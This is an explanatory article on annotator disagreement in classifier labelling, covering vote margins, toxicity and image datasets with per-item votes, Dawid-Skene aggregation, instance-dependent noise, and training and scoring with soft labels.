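# Annotator Disagreement as a Measure of Label Ambiguity and a Cost Signal for Classifiers

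## Votes, confidence ratings and misclassification costs: the basics

Annotator disagreement occurs when people label the same example, such as a comment or an image, differently. It matters in machine learning because developers use such labels to train and test many systems that sort things into categories. Developers usually keep the most common label and discard the other votes. Some researchers instead use all the votes to measure how ambiguous an example is and, more recently, to decide how heavily a mistake on that example should count.

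Ten people judge two comments on a news site. All ten call the first comment toxic, while six call the second toxic and four do not. An ordinary dataset records only the majority label, so both comments are labeled "toxic" and the vote split is lost. Kang and Mussmann (2026) use this pair of votes in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* to explain why that loss matters. A moderator could defend either decision on the 6–4 comment, but the wrong decision on the 10–0 comment is a plain failure.

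### Classifiers, votes and ratings

A classifier is a program that assigns each example to a category. Here it takes the text of a comment and outputs "toxic" or "not toxic". Developers usually score it by its error rate, the share of test examples on which its output differs from the stored label. Annotators, who can be people or language models, supply the labels, and the stored label is normally their majority vote, the answer most of them gave.

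If one classifier gets only the split comment right and another gets only the unanimous comment right, both have an error rate of 50%. But none of the ten annotators agree with the first classifier about the comment it missed, while four agree with the second about the comment it is counted as getting wrong.

Several simple numbers describe how the annotators' votes split, which the majority label doesn't show. The vote fraction, p, is the share of an example's annotators who chose "yes". It is 1.0 for the first comment and 0.6 for the second. The vote margin is the share of "yes" votes minus the share of "no" votes, or 2p − 1, which is 1.0 for the first comment and 0.2 for the second. The sign of the margin gives the majority label, and its absolute value shows how lopsided the vote was. A margin of zero means an even split, and a margin of −1 means a unanimous "no".

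A soft label is the full distribution of the votes, which a developer can use as the training target in place of a single label. The soft label of the split comment is 60% toxic and 40% not toxic. With only two categories, the soft label gives the same information as the vote fraction. With ten, it also shows where the dissenting votes went, for example whether the other votes on an image that most people call a cat were for "dog" or for "truck".

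None of these numbers includes how many people voted. Three out of three and ten out of ten both give p = 1, but ten out of ten is much stronger evidence. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a certain comment toxic. Three annotators picked at random will all vote the same way 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), while ten will do so only about 0.6% of the time. A dataset with three votes per item will therefore contain a fair number of contested examples with unanimous votes.

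When only one annotator is available, a confidence rating substitutes for the vote. The annotator places the example on a scale, typically of five or seven points, from certain "no" to certain "yes". On a seven-point scale, someone might give the first comment a 7 and the second a 5. Kang and Mussmann subtract the midpoint, here 4, which leaves 3 and 1. The results resemble vote margins, since the sign gives the label and the size gives the confidence. But a rating reflects one annotator's judgement rather than how a group divided, and a person can be very sure of an opinion that few others share.

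### What a mistake costs

A misclassification cost is the loss from getting a particular example wrong. Bank fraud is the standard illustration because the loss is a sum of money. In a scheme that Kang and Mussmann take from Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015), missing a fraudulent transaction (a false negative) costs the amount of the transaction, while flagging a legitimate one (a false positive) costs a fixed administrative sum to investigate it.

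Classifiers with the same error rate can cost a bank very different amounts. In an invented example, three classifiers each check 1,000 transactions and make ten mistakes, so all have an error rate of 1%. The first misses ten frauds of 20 euros each, which costs the bank 200 euros. The second misses ten frauds of 5,000 euros each, which costs it 50,000 euros. The third raises ten false alarms, which cost 100 euros in total if each investigation costs 10 euros.

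The bank can make this calculation because it has the amounts on file. No such records exist for toxic comments. When a moderation system lets an abusive comment through, it harms readers, some of whom may quietly stop taking part. When it deletes a harmless one, the writer is annoyed and perhaps leaves. Measuring only the error rate does not avoid the need for costs, because it implicitly gives every mistake the same cost. Kang and Mussmann argue that even rough costs are more informative than equal ones. They propose deriving costs from the votes, so that a mistake on the 10–0 comment has a high cost and a mistake on the 6–4 comment has a low one. Their summary score, normalized excess cost, is the share of a test set's total cost that falls on the misclassified examples.

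A cost based on the amount of a fraudulent transfer does not depend on how hard the fraud was to spot, since a well-disguised theft of 5,000 euros costs the bank as much as a clumsy one. A cost based on votes, however, depends on how obvious the answer was to the annotators. Obvious cases are often serious too, but not always. Ten readers may agree at once that a schoolyard insult is toxic and then split over a veiled threat that does far more damage.

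### Three datasets with the votes still attached

Most public datasets contain only the final label. The exceptions are valuable, and three of them come up repeatedly in work on disagreement.

Civil Comments was a plugin for reader comments on independent news sites. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, its public comments date from 2015 to 2017 and appeared on about 50 English-language sites; when the service closed, its operators left them in an open archive. Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, then asked crowd workers to rate them. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) report in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the resulting dataset has 1.8 million comments, 8% of which count as toxic. A classifier that never flagged anything would thus have an error rate of 8%, so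 an error rate of 5% is less impressive than it sounds. The raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation. Raters therefore had to guess at another person's reaction, which makes some disagreement unavoidable.

The number of votes per comment varies widely. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives 3 to 10 raters per comment, with up to thousands for some, and almost 9,000 raters in all. The first comment in the training data has four votes. The two comments in the example above, with ten votes each, are at the upper end of the normal range.

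The released toxicity score is p, the fraction of annotators who called the comment toxic. Jigsaw then used the data for a public competition, so many researchers call the dataset "Jigsaw". The competition turned the score into a yes-or-no label, with a score of 0.5 or more counting as toxic (Hugging Face's dataset card, *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*). With ten raters, every result from 5–5 to 10–0 is labeled toxic, but one changed vote, from 5–5 to 4–6, flips the label.

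The Turkey dataset was built to train a network to detect pecking wounds. Turkeys peck one another, sometimes fatally, and the sight of blood sets off more pecking, so farmers need to find wounded birds quickly. For *Learn to Train*, Volkmann, Brünger and colleagues (2021) hung three cameras in a German research barn with 2,170 hens. Observers marked possible injuries on the images. The team then cut out a small piece of image around each mark and showed it to three observers, who answered "injury" or "no injury" without knowing whether a person or the network had made the mark. All three gave the same answer on 81.5% of the 6,895 pieces that received three opinions.

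Machine-learning researchers now use the version of the dataset from *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022). It has 8,040 images in three categories (head injury, plumage injury, no injury), and the team hired workers who increased the number of annotations fivefold. Images now have an average of 14.85 annotations each, but the number varies widely between images, with a standard deviation of 20.95. Kang and Mussmann reduce the three categories to two, injured or not. This also affects disagreement, because annotators choosing among three categories can disagree about where a wound is as well as whether there is one.

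CIFAR-10H has the most labels per item of the three. It builds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, from airplane to truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to sort 200 images each from the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. The ten labels appeared around each image in shuffled positions, and every 20 trials an obvious picture came up to check attention. The researchers removed 14 people who did badly on those checks. This left 511,400 judgments, an average of 51 per image and never fewer than 47, so a single vote changes an image's vote fraction by only about two percentage points.

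Most of these images are easy to label. Schmarje and colleagues report that an average of 95% of the votes on an image go to its most popular label. But among the images that CIFAR-10 labels "cat", the share of annotators who chose "cat" ranges from 100% down to 4%, and some of these images have a majority for dog, frog or deer. If a classifier outputs "frog" for an image that most annotators called a frog, it is wrong according to the official label but agrees with most of the annotators.

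### Why a vote splits

Split votes are common, at least on questions about toxicity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports some form of disagreement on 85% of comments. The figure is high partly because participants had more ways to differ than in a yes-or-no vote. They rated toxicity on a scale with several levels and also said whether they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform, and a difference on either question counted as disagreement.

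A 6–4 split can arise in at least three ways. An annotator may slip, for instance by clicking the wrong one of ten shuffled labels. The example may be ambiguous, meaning that more than one label is defensible. A shadow on white feathers can look like a wound, and the Civil Comments raters did not see the message a comment was replying to, so they could not always tell a joke from an attack. Or the example may be clear to everyone, but the annotators disagree because they have different standards for what is rude.

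Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes annotation mistakes from "human label variation", meaning well-founded differences that come from an ambiguous example, an unsure annotator, a real difference of opinion or a question with several right answers. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Schmarje and colleagues make a similar distinction for images. They call a label noisy when the cause is human error, and ambiguous when the cause is a poor picture, imprecise instructions or subjective interpretation. They then use the two words interchangeably because they often do not separate the causes.

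The vote count alone is limited evidence of why annotators disagree. If ten annotators label clearly toxic comments and each independently makes a mistake 5% of the time, nearly a third of the comments will get a 9–1 vote, so a single dissenting vote is weak evidence of anything. Four or more mistakes will occur on about one comment in a thousand, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for most 6–4 votes unless annotators make mistakes much more often than that. The count can't distinguish an ambiguous comment from a clear one that readers disagree about, because both can produce a 6–4 vote. Evidence about the causes has to come from elsewhere, such as asking the same annotators again or knowing who they are.

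How a researcher handles a split vote depends on which of these causes seems most important. The oldest approach treats dissenting votes as errors and tries to infer the one correct label. Another treats the spread of votes as the right answer, which a classifier should learn to reproduce. Kang and Mussmann keep a single label for each example and use the lopsidedness of the vote to set the misclassification cost. Others think a 6–4 vote may come from two groups of readers who are each confident in their answer, in which case any single label or cost averages answers that should be kept separate.

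## Disagreement as labelling error

The view that dissenting votes are errors starts from cases with a definite answer. A turkey, for example, either has a pecking wound or it doesn't. If two observers answer "injury" and a third answers "no injury", at least one of them is wrong, and a vet could tell which by examining the bird. On this view, each vote is an imperfect reading of the one right label.

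This view is attractive partly because it explains how extra votes help. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote when annotators err independently. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. If each is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97% of the time, and adding more annotators helps little. A split vote is then mainly a reason to collect more votes on that example, and Ipeirotis and colleagues found that spending the labelling budget on uncertain examples worked better than spreading it evenly.

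A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, though. If three annotators are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best annotator alone. A developer would like to give the better annotators more weight, but measuring their accuracy seems to require the right labels, which the developer doesn't have.

### The Dawid–Skene method

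The standard solution to this circularity comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out to estimate how often clinicians make mistakes in patient records when the patient's true state is unknown. Their data came from five anaesthetists who rated the fitness of 45 patients for surgery on a four-point scale. All five worked from the same forms, and one rated the whole set three times, several weeks apart. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyse these data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

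The method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating each annotator's accuracy. Suppose five annotators, A to E, check ten images of turkeys for injuries. On the first nine images, A and B agree with the majority, while C dissents on images 1–3, D on 4–6 and E on 7–9. On image 10, A and B answer "injury" and the other three answer "no injury".

1. *Guess the labels.* The majority vote is a reasonable start, so image 10 gets "no injury".
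2. *Estimate each annotator's accuracy against those labels.* A and B disagree with the guess once in ten images, which makes them 90% accurate. C, D and E disagree three times each, which makes them 70% accurate.
3. *Re-estimate the labels, giving better annotators more weight.* Someone who is 90% accurate is right nine times for every mistake, so each of the votes from A and B multiplies the odds by 9. A vote from C, D or E multiplies them by only 7/3. On image 10 that gives 9 × 9 = 81 in favour of "injury" and (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 against. The probability of an injury is now 86%, and the label flips.
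4. *Repeat until the numbers settle.* With image 10 now probably an injury, the estimated accuracy of A and B rises to 98% and that of the other three falls to 61%. The next pass puts the probability of an injury above 99%.

This example treats injuries as being as common as their absence and gives each annotator a single accuracy. The full method also estimates how common each category is, and it gives every annotator a table of error rates, with a row for each true category. The table matters because mistakes are often lopsided. An observer who flags every faint mark will miss few wounds but raise many false alarms, so a "no injury" from that person is worth more than an "injury". In symbols, the probability that an example belongs to category k is proportional to

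π(k) × θ₁(k, v₁) × θ₂(k, v₂) × …

where π(k) is the share of examples in category k, and θ₁(k, v₁) is the probability that annotator 1 gives the answer v₁ when the right answer is k. Multiplying the terms is legitimate only if annotators make their mistakes independently of one another once the true category is fixed.

Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", meaning that it reliably moves towards the error rates that best fit the votes. The best fit can still be implausible. In the turkey example, the estimated accuracy of A and B keeps rising towards 100%, based on only ten images. Pullin and colleagues note that the procedure often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Their own version starts instead from a weak assumption, worth about eight imaginary ratings, that annotators are right 60% of the time. The method also estimates the accuracy of A and B from their agreement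 with other people, so if they shared a habit of mistaking shadows for wounds, it could not detect this on image 10.

### What a 6–4 vote means on this view

The same reasoning gives the vote count a precise meaning. Assume that every annotator has the same accuracy q, that they err independently, and that toxic and harmless comments are equally common before anyone votes. If a comment is toxic, the probability of a particular set of y "yes" votes and n "no" votes is qʸ(1 − q)ⁿ. If it is harmless, the probability is (1 − q)ʸqⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the comment is toxic, (q/(1 − q)) to the power y − n, and taking logarithms gives

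log-odds of "yes" = (y − n) × ln(q/(1 − q)).

With q = 0.8, each vote in the "yes" lead multiplies the odds that "toxic" is the right label by 4. A 6–4 vote gives odds of 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. A 10–0 vote gives odds of about a million to one.

The vote margin therefore measures how much to trust the label, not how bad a mistake would be. If the 6–4 comment really is toxic, passing it is as serious a mistake as passing the 10–0 comment. The expected cost is lower only because there is a 6% chance that the label is wrong. If every real mistake counts as 1, answering "not toxic" on the 6–4 comment has an expected cost of 16/17 and answering "toxic" has an expected cost of 1/17, a difference of 15/17, or 0.88. On the unanimous comment the difference is almost exactly 1. Setting the cost equal to the vote margin would give 0.2 for the 6–4 comment and 1.0 for the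 unanimous one, which on this view greatly understates the mistake on the 6–4 comment.

The 94% depends on how common toxic comments are assumed to be. If 8% are toxic, as in Civil Comments, a 6–4 vote raises the probability that a comment is toxic to only 58%. A 5–5 vote leaves it at 8%, although the Jigsaw competition counted such comments as toxic.

Unlike the vote margin, the formula depends only on the size of the lead, so a 2–0 vote is as informative as a 6–4 vote. A 60–40 vote has the same margin as a 6–4 vote, 0.2, yet the formula puts the odds that the majority is right at over a trillion to one. Those odds are hard to believe because they assume that annotators are 80% accurate on every comment. If that were true, 100 annotators would give 60 or fewer right answers on fewer than one comment in 200,000. A researcher who regularly sees 60–40 votes should conclude that accuracy varies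 between comments, or that some comments have no single right label.

### Estimating the noise and correcting for it

So far q has been a guess, but researchers can estimate it from how often annotators agree. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, work from Cohen's kappa (κ), a common agreement statistic. It compares the agreement between two annotators with what they would reach by chance, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both annotators have the same error rate, spread their errors evenly over the wrong categories, and label C equally common categories, the error rate is

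(1 − 1/C) × (1 − √κ).

The formula takes the square root of kappa because comparing two annotators counts the noise twice, once for each annotator. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question agree on 68% of examples (0.8² + 0.2²), against 50% by chance. Kappa is then 0.18/0.5 = 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the formula gives the correct error rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. When the individual votes are available, Bucarelli and colleagues tabulate how often each pair of answers occurs together, then use a matrix square root to recover how often annotators confuse each category with each of the others.

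A developer can use the estimated error rates in training in two ways. One is to replace each example's votes with the probability that each label is right. For a 6–4 vote at 80% accuracy, the training target becomes 94% toxic and 6% not, instead of the 60% and 40% of an ordinary soft label. Bucarelli and colleagues prove that this target converges to complete certainty about one label as the number of annotators grows. An ordinary soft label converges to the share of people who would vote "toxic", which need not be 0% or 100%.

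The other way is to keep one noisy label per example and correct the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The "forward" correction converts the classifier's probabilities for the true label into probabilities for the annotator's answer. If the classifier gives a comment a 95% chance of being toxic, an annotator who is wrong 20% of the time has a 77% chance of calling it toxic (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), and training compares that 77% with the recorded label. The "backward" correction changes the penalty itself. At 20% noise, the penalty for a comment labeled "toxic" becomes 4/3 of the usual penalty minus 1/3 of the penalty for the opposite label. Over many noisy labels, the corrected penalties average out to the penalty that clean labels would have given.

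Bucarelli and colleagues tested the adjusted training targets on several datasets, and the gains were large where they had simulated the noise. On TrashNet, a set of photographs of recyclable objects, they simulated six annotators per image with known confusion rates, and accuracy rose from 68.2% with majority labels to 73.6%. On CIFAR-10N, a set of CIFAR-10 images with three labels each from Mechanical Turk workers, accuracy rose only from 73.6% to 74.1%. The method works well when annotators behave as the theory assumes, but the CIFAR-10N result is weak evidence that real annotators do, and Bucarelli and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are not guaranteed to hold for that dataset.

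### Noise that depends on the example

The least realistic of those assumptions is that mistakes are equally likely on every example. Annotators rarely misjudge a plain insult but often misjudge sarcasm. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) let the chance of a flipped label, f, vary from example to example, as long as it stays below one half and doesn't depend on the true label. They prove that the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels is still the best on the true ones. They also show that recovering the true error rate from noisy labels requires weighting each example by 1/(1 − 2f).

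This weight is larger for contested comments, because a right answer to one raises the noisy score only slightly and needs scaling up. Suppose a developer labels each comment by asking one annotator at random. If 60% of annotators would get a comment right, f is 0.4 and the weight is 5, compared with a weight of 1 if all of them would. The weight is the exact reciprocal of the vote margin, so multiplying by the margin instead, on the ground that mistakes on contested comments matter less, has the opposite effect.

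Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009) instead recommends keeping contested examples out of the data. It treats examples as either easy, in which case all annotators agree, or hard, in which case each annotator in effect flips a coin. Some hard examples then look easy because the annotators agree by chance. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 examples, kappa can be 0.8, which most researchers would consider good. But the 100 disagreements suggest that about 100 of the agreed examples are also hard, and the number could plausibly be 125, or nearly 14% of the apparently clean data. Five annotators are much safer than two, since five fair coins all match only 1 time in 16.

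Hard examples in the training data can damage a classifier's performance on easy ones, an effect that Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) call "hard case bias" in *Learning with Annotation Noise*. Evenly scattered labelling mistakes tend to cancel out, but hard examples often resemble one another, so their random labels are concentrated in one region. If that region by chance gets a surplus of wrong labels, the classifier shifts its boundary to fit them and misclassifies easy examples nearby. For a learner that minimises the number of training errors, the worst case is mild and shrinks as the data grows. With 10,000 examples, 15% of them hard, it is about 1%. For the voted perceptron, an algorithm then popular in language processing, their simplified analysis found that the damage could persist however large the dataset.

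Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) later tested the idea on real annotations in *Difficult Cases*. Twenty students judged whether each new word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier one. A word counted as easy if at least 17 students said it was related or at most two did. A classifier trained only on easy words got 78.1% of easy test words right. Adding hard words to the training data lowered this to 76.4% but raised accuracy on hard test words from 64.3% to 65.4%.

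The hard word "deck", from a text about an observation deck, shows how the damage came about. The classifier judged relatedness from two clues, one from a dictionary and one from how words are used in newspapers. The dictionary clue linked "deck" to "buy", because "deck" can mean a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean bribe, but most students saw no connection. After training on examples like this, the classifier gave the dictionary clue less weight and missed clear pairs such as "stall" and "market", which the dictionary clue correctly linked.

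This result is compatible with the proof by Menon and colleagues, which assumes unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to learn any pattern. An experiment using a linear classifier with two clues is far from those conditions. Hard case bias is thus partly a limitation of the classifier, and a 1.7-point loss in one small experiment is weak evidence of how much it would affect a large modern model. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also do not assume that every example has a right label. They want to exclude hard cases from test sets because current linguistic theory cannot determine the correct label, and they contrast this with medicine, where even a patient who is hard to diagnose presumably has some condition.

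### When annotators make the same mistake

All the calculations so far assume that annotators make errors independently, but often they don't. The Civil Comments raters, for example, did not see the message a comment was replying to, so they could all miss the same joke.

A small change to the earlier example shows how much this matters. Annotators are still right 80% of the time overall, and toxic and harmless comments are still equally common. However, 80% of comments are now plain, and annotators get these right 90% of the time, while the other 20% are misleading, and annotators get these right only 40% of the time. The probability that a comment is toxic after a 6–4 vote for "toxic" falls from 94% to 38%, so the majority is more likely wrong than right. Only about 1% of plain comments split six to four in either direction, compared with 36% of misleading ones, so the split is a strong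 sign that the comment is misleading. Unanimous votes are also less reliable. They are wrong about once in 230 cases, compared with about once in a million if errors were independent at 80% accuracy.

In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) prove that some error remains no matter how many noisy labels a developer collects, unless clean labels or strong extra assumptions are available. Their result applies to noise that depends on both the example and its true label, as when annotators miss most veiled threats but rarely flag harmless remarks.

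Language models make the problem worse when they serve as annotators, because they share training data and designs. In the extreme case, six copies of one model, run without randomness, all give the same label, so their six votes should count as one. If the six copies vote "yes" and four independent annotators vote "no", the effective count is 1–4 instead of 6–4, and the probability of "yes" falls from 94% to 1.5%.

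Defenders of the one-label view answer that these are faults of a simple model, and that a better one can drop the bad assumption while still giving each example a single right label. One such model, GLAD, gives each annotator an ability and each example a difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends GLAD when some items are inherently harder than others, and Dawid–Skene when annotators make some kinds of error more than others. Difficulty explains why 60–40 votes are common, but it does not explain a shared misreading, because in GLAD a hard example pushes a competent annotator's accuracy down towards 50% and never below it.

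Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, address shared mistakes by estimating how strongly each pair of annotators tends to vote together beyond what the true label explains. Their model then gives less weight to agreement between annotators who usually agree. They had six language models judge comments from the Civil Comments data. A majority vote matched the reference label 69% of the time, a vote weighted by estimated accuracy 72%, and their most detailed model 79%. They also prove that methods that assume independence can keep making a fixed share of errors no matter how many annotators vote, even if every annotator is better than chance.

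Another repair is to drop the fixed categories. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining ratings from language models, uses the Dawid–Skene model as a baseline but notes that this model is wrong when quality varies continuously. Toxicity may well vary continuously too. If comments run from mild to vicious with no natural break, an annotator who calls a borderline comment harmless may have understood it correctly but drawn the line in a different place.

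Better models make the one-label view much harder to refute, but they cannot determine a contested example's true label from votes alone. In the example with misleading comments, if the annotators' accuracy on those comments were 60% instead of 40%, every pattern of votes would remain exactly as common, because a toxic comment that 40% of people call toxic looks the same as a harmless one that 40% call toxic. Yet the probability that a 6–4 majority is right would rise from 38% to 73%. Only an outside check on the true labels can separate the two cases. A vet can provide one for turkey wounds, but for toxicity, Balasubramanian and colleagues had to take the annotators' majority vote as the truth.

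## Disagreement as a distribution to be learned

Since no outside check can show whether a comment is really toxic, some researchers treat the split among readers as the correct answer instead of looking for a hidden right label. If 60% of readers find a comment toxic and 40% don't, a good classifier, on this view, should predict 60/40.

Plank argues that assuming a single right label makes sense when nearly everyone would agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but makes less sense for toxicity or indirect answers. For example, when someone asks "Everything ok?" and hears "I'm just mad at my agent", listeners can reasonably take the reply as a yes or a no. Plank also objects that most papers introducing a way to learn from disagreement still score it against one label per example, which cannot show whether a classifier has learned which comments divide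 people.

A soft label contains both human label variation and slips, and Plank calls separating the two an open problem. If every annotator hits the wrong button 5% of the time, a comment that everyone considers toxic gets about 95% of the votes, and one that 60% consider toxic gets 59%. Rare slips therefore do this approach little harm. At a slip rate of 20%, the figures are 80% and 56%, and a comment that everyone considers toxic starts to look contested.

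### Training on all the votes

Most classifiers output a probability for each category and are trained to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For a single label, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to that label. If q is the predicted probability of "toxic", the penalty is −ln q when the label is "toxic" and −ln(1 − q) when it is "not toxic".

Soft-label training weights these two penalties by the vote shares. For a 6–4 comment,

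penalty = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

Repeated labelling makes each vote a separate training example. The classifier sees the comment ten times, six times with the label "toxic" and four times with "not toxic". The average penalty over the ten is

(6 × (−ln q) + 4 × (−ln(1 − q))) / 10,

which is the same expression. Both methods therefore have the same target. The penalty is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67. At q = 0.99 it is 1.85, almost entirely because of the four "not toxic" votes. The excess over the lowest possible value, here about 1.2, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far a prediction is from the votes. Majority-vote training keeps only the term −ln q, which falls to zero as q approaches 1. It thus rewards complete certainty about a comment that four in ten annotators considered harmless.

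In practice the two methods can still give different classifiers. Under repeated labelling, an example with 50 votes counts ten times as much as one with five, unless the developer corrects for this. The votes on one comment also reach the classifier at different training steps, so each step moves its prediction towards one answer or the other, and only the average effect is towards 60%. Repeated labelling also multiplies the size of the training set by the number of votes per example, which slows training.

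Neither method needs many votes per example. A soft label based on three votes can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it is always wrong for a comment that 60% of people would call toxic. But it is right on average, and because the penalty is a weighted sum of the votes, the errors cancel over many similar comments. Errors in majority labels do not cancel. With three annotators, 65% of such comments get the label "toxic", and the share approaches 100% as the number of annotators grows.

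### Early results

The CIFAR-10H votes came from an early large test of soft labels. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image-recognition network on 9,000 images at a time, once with the official CIFAR-10 labels and once with the vote distributions as soft labels. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which were not used to train these networks, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a test set deliberately chosen to be less like the training images, in which, for example, a zebra counted as a horse and a gazelle as a deer, they raised it from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks trained on soft labels also had much lower confidence in their wrong answers and only slightly lower confidence in their right ones.

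In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained the networks fully on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned them on the votes. In one version, they drew one label at random from each image's votes on each pass through the data, so an image with a 60/40 split between cat and dog would be labeled cat on most passes and dog on the rest. This sampling matched human uncertainty about as well as using the whole distribution did. Giving every cat image the same average "cat" distribution worked less well, so the votes held useful information about individual images as well as about which animals people tend to confuse.

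In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the official label and, as a second task with a separate output, the soft label, which is the distribution of annotators' votes. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to as much as 86.8% at identifying parts of speech, and from 73.6% to as much as 77.1% at judging whether a stem belonged to a word. Fornaciari and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Jamison and Gurevych, who used agreement to filter and weight training examples and got no consistent improvement.

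### Scoring a predicted distribution

Ordinary accuracy reduces the annotators' votes and the classifier's prediction each to a single label before comparing them. If 55% of annotators vote "toxic" and a classifier predicts 45%, the classifier is counted as wrong, although it missed by only ten percentage points. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (Harju and Mesaros, 2023) describes a larger loss of information in a competition on recognising everyday sounds. The organisers counted a sound as present if its soft label exceeded 0.5, and six of the 17 kinds of sound exceeded that threshold so rarely that they dropped out of the evaluation.

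Harju and Mesaros instead measure how much the prediction and the votes overlap. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, apply the same idea to text and call the result soft accuracy. For each category, take the smaller of the vote share and the predicted probability, then add these up:

soft accuracy = min(P₁, Q₁) + min(P₂, Q₂) + …

where P is the distribution of votes and Q the predicted distribution. For a 6–4 comment, a prediction of 60/40 scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and a prediction of 100/0 scores 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. The score for a test set is the average over its examples. If every vote is unanimous and every prediction is certain, soft accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Multiplying the shares instead of taking the smaller one would not work, because even a perfect prediction of 60/40 would then score only 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

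The Jensen–Shannon divergence is an older alternative. It averages the two distributions, measures the KL divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the results. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Kurniawan and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher scores are better.

Soft accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon score can differ widely. Suppose annotators split 50/50 and a classifier predicts 20/80. Soft accuracy is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The average of the two distributions is 35/65, which gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.07 and, subtracting from 1, a score of 0.93. Most people would read 0.93 as nearly perfect, even though the classifier gives four-to-one odds where the annotators split evenly. Even a prediction of 0/100 gets a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.69. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that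 soft accuracy is never higher than the Jensen–Shannon score, and they recommend reporting both but relying on soft accuracy when readers need to interpret the number.

Cross-entropy works well as a training penalty but is awkward as a score. Lower is better, yet a perfect prediction for a comment that split annotators 6–4 gets 0.67, while a poor prediction of 60/40 for a unanimous comment gets 0.51. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, dropped it from the third round of a public competition on learning from disagreement, citing evidence that it has several counterintuitive properties. One of the competition's two tasks was to predict soft labels. In an example from its data, Steve says "hi!", someone answers "hi", and four annotators rate the answer's sarcasm from 1 to 6. Two give it a 1, one a 2 and one a 3, so the correct prediction is 50% for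 1, 25% for 2 and 25% for 3.

For unordered categories, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted distribution and the annotators' distribution. Soft accuracy equals 1 minus half this distance, so the two measures contain the same information. For rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If every annotator gives a 2, predictions of 3 and 6 have the same Manhattan distance, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4.

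### A comparison of 14 training methods

Kurniawan and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons of training methods, using six datasets that covered hate speech, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic, inference between sentences, moral sentiment and the areas of law relevant to a person's legal problem. The number of annotators per example ranged from about three to 100. They trained a small language model with roughly 100 million parameters on each dataset, and also trained LLaMA 3, with 8 billion, on the English ones. They ran every method three times and scored it in six ways, two of which used only single labels. They counted the two parts of one dataset separately, which brought the total to 78 combinations of dataset, model and score.

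Soft labels and repeated labelling each clearly beat majority-vote training in 68 of the 78 cases, and at least one of the two was among the best methods in 70. They also did better than more elaborate methods, including several that Kurniawan and colleagues had designed. Some of these used soft accuracy or the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the training loss, but they seldom beat the two simple methods even on the measure used in training.

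Soft labels and repeated labelling each failed to clearly beat majority voting in ten combinations, and the two lists only partly overlap. Five of the exceptions for repeated labelling came from the Arabic dataset, which has only about 1,000 examples with three annotators each and gave erratic results for every method. Nearly all the other exceptions, for both methods, involved LLaMA. More importantly, most of the exceptions concern scores that use single labels. Soft labels fell short in eight of the 26 combinations with such scores, but in only two of the 52 that compare distributions. Repeated labelling fell short in seven of the 26 and three of the 52. The headline result is therefore mainly about predicting distributions, and the evidence that these methods also give better single labels is favourable but less consistent.

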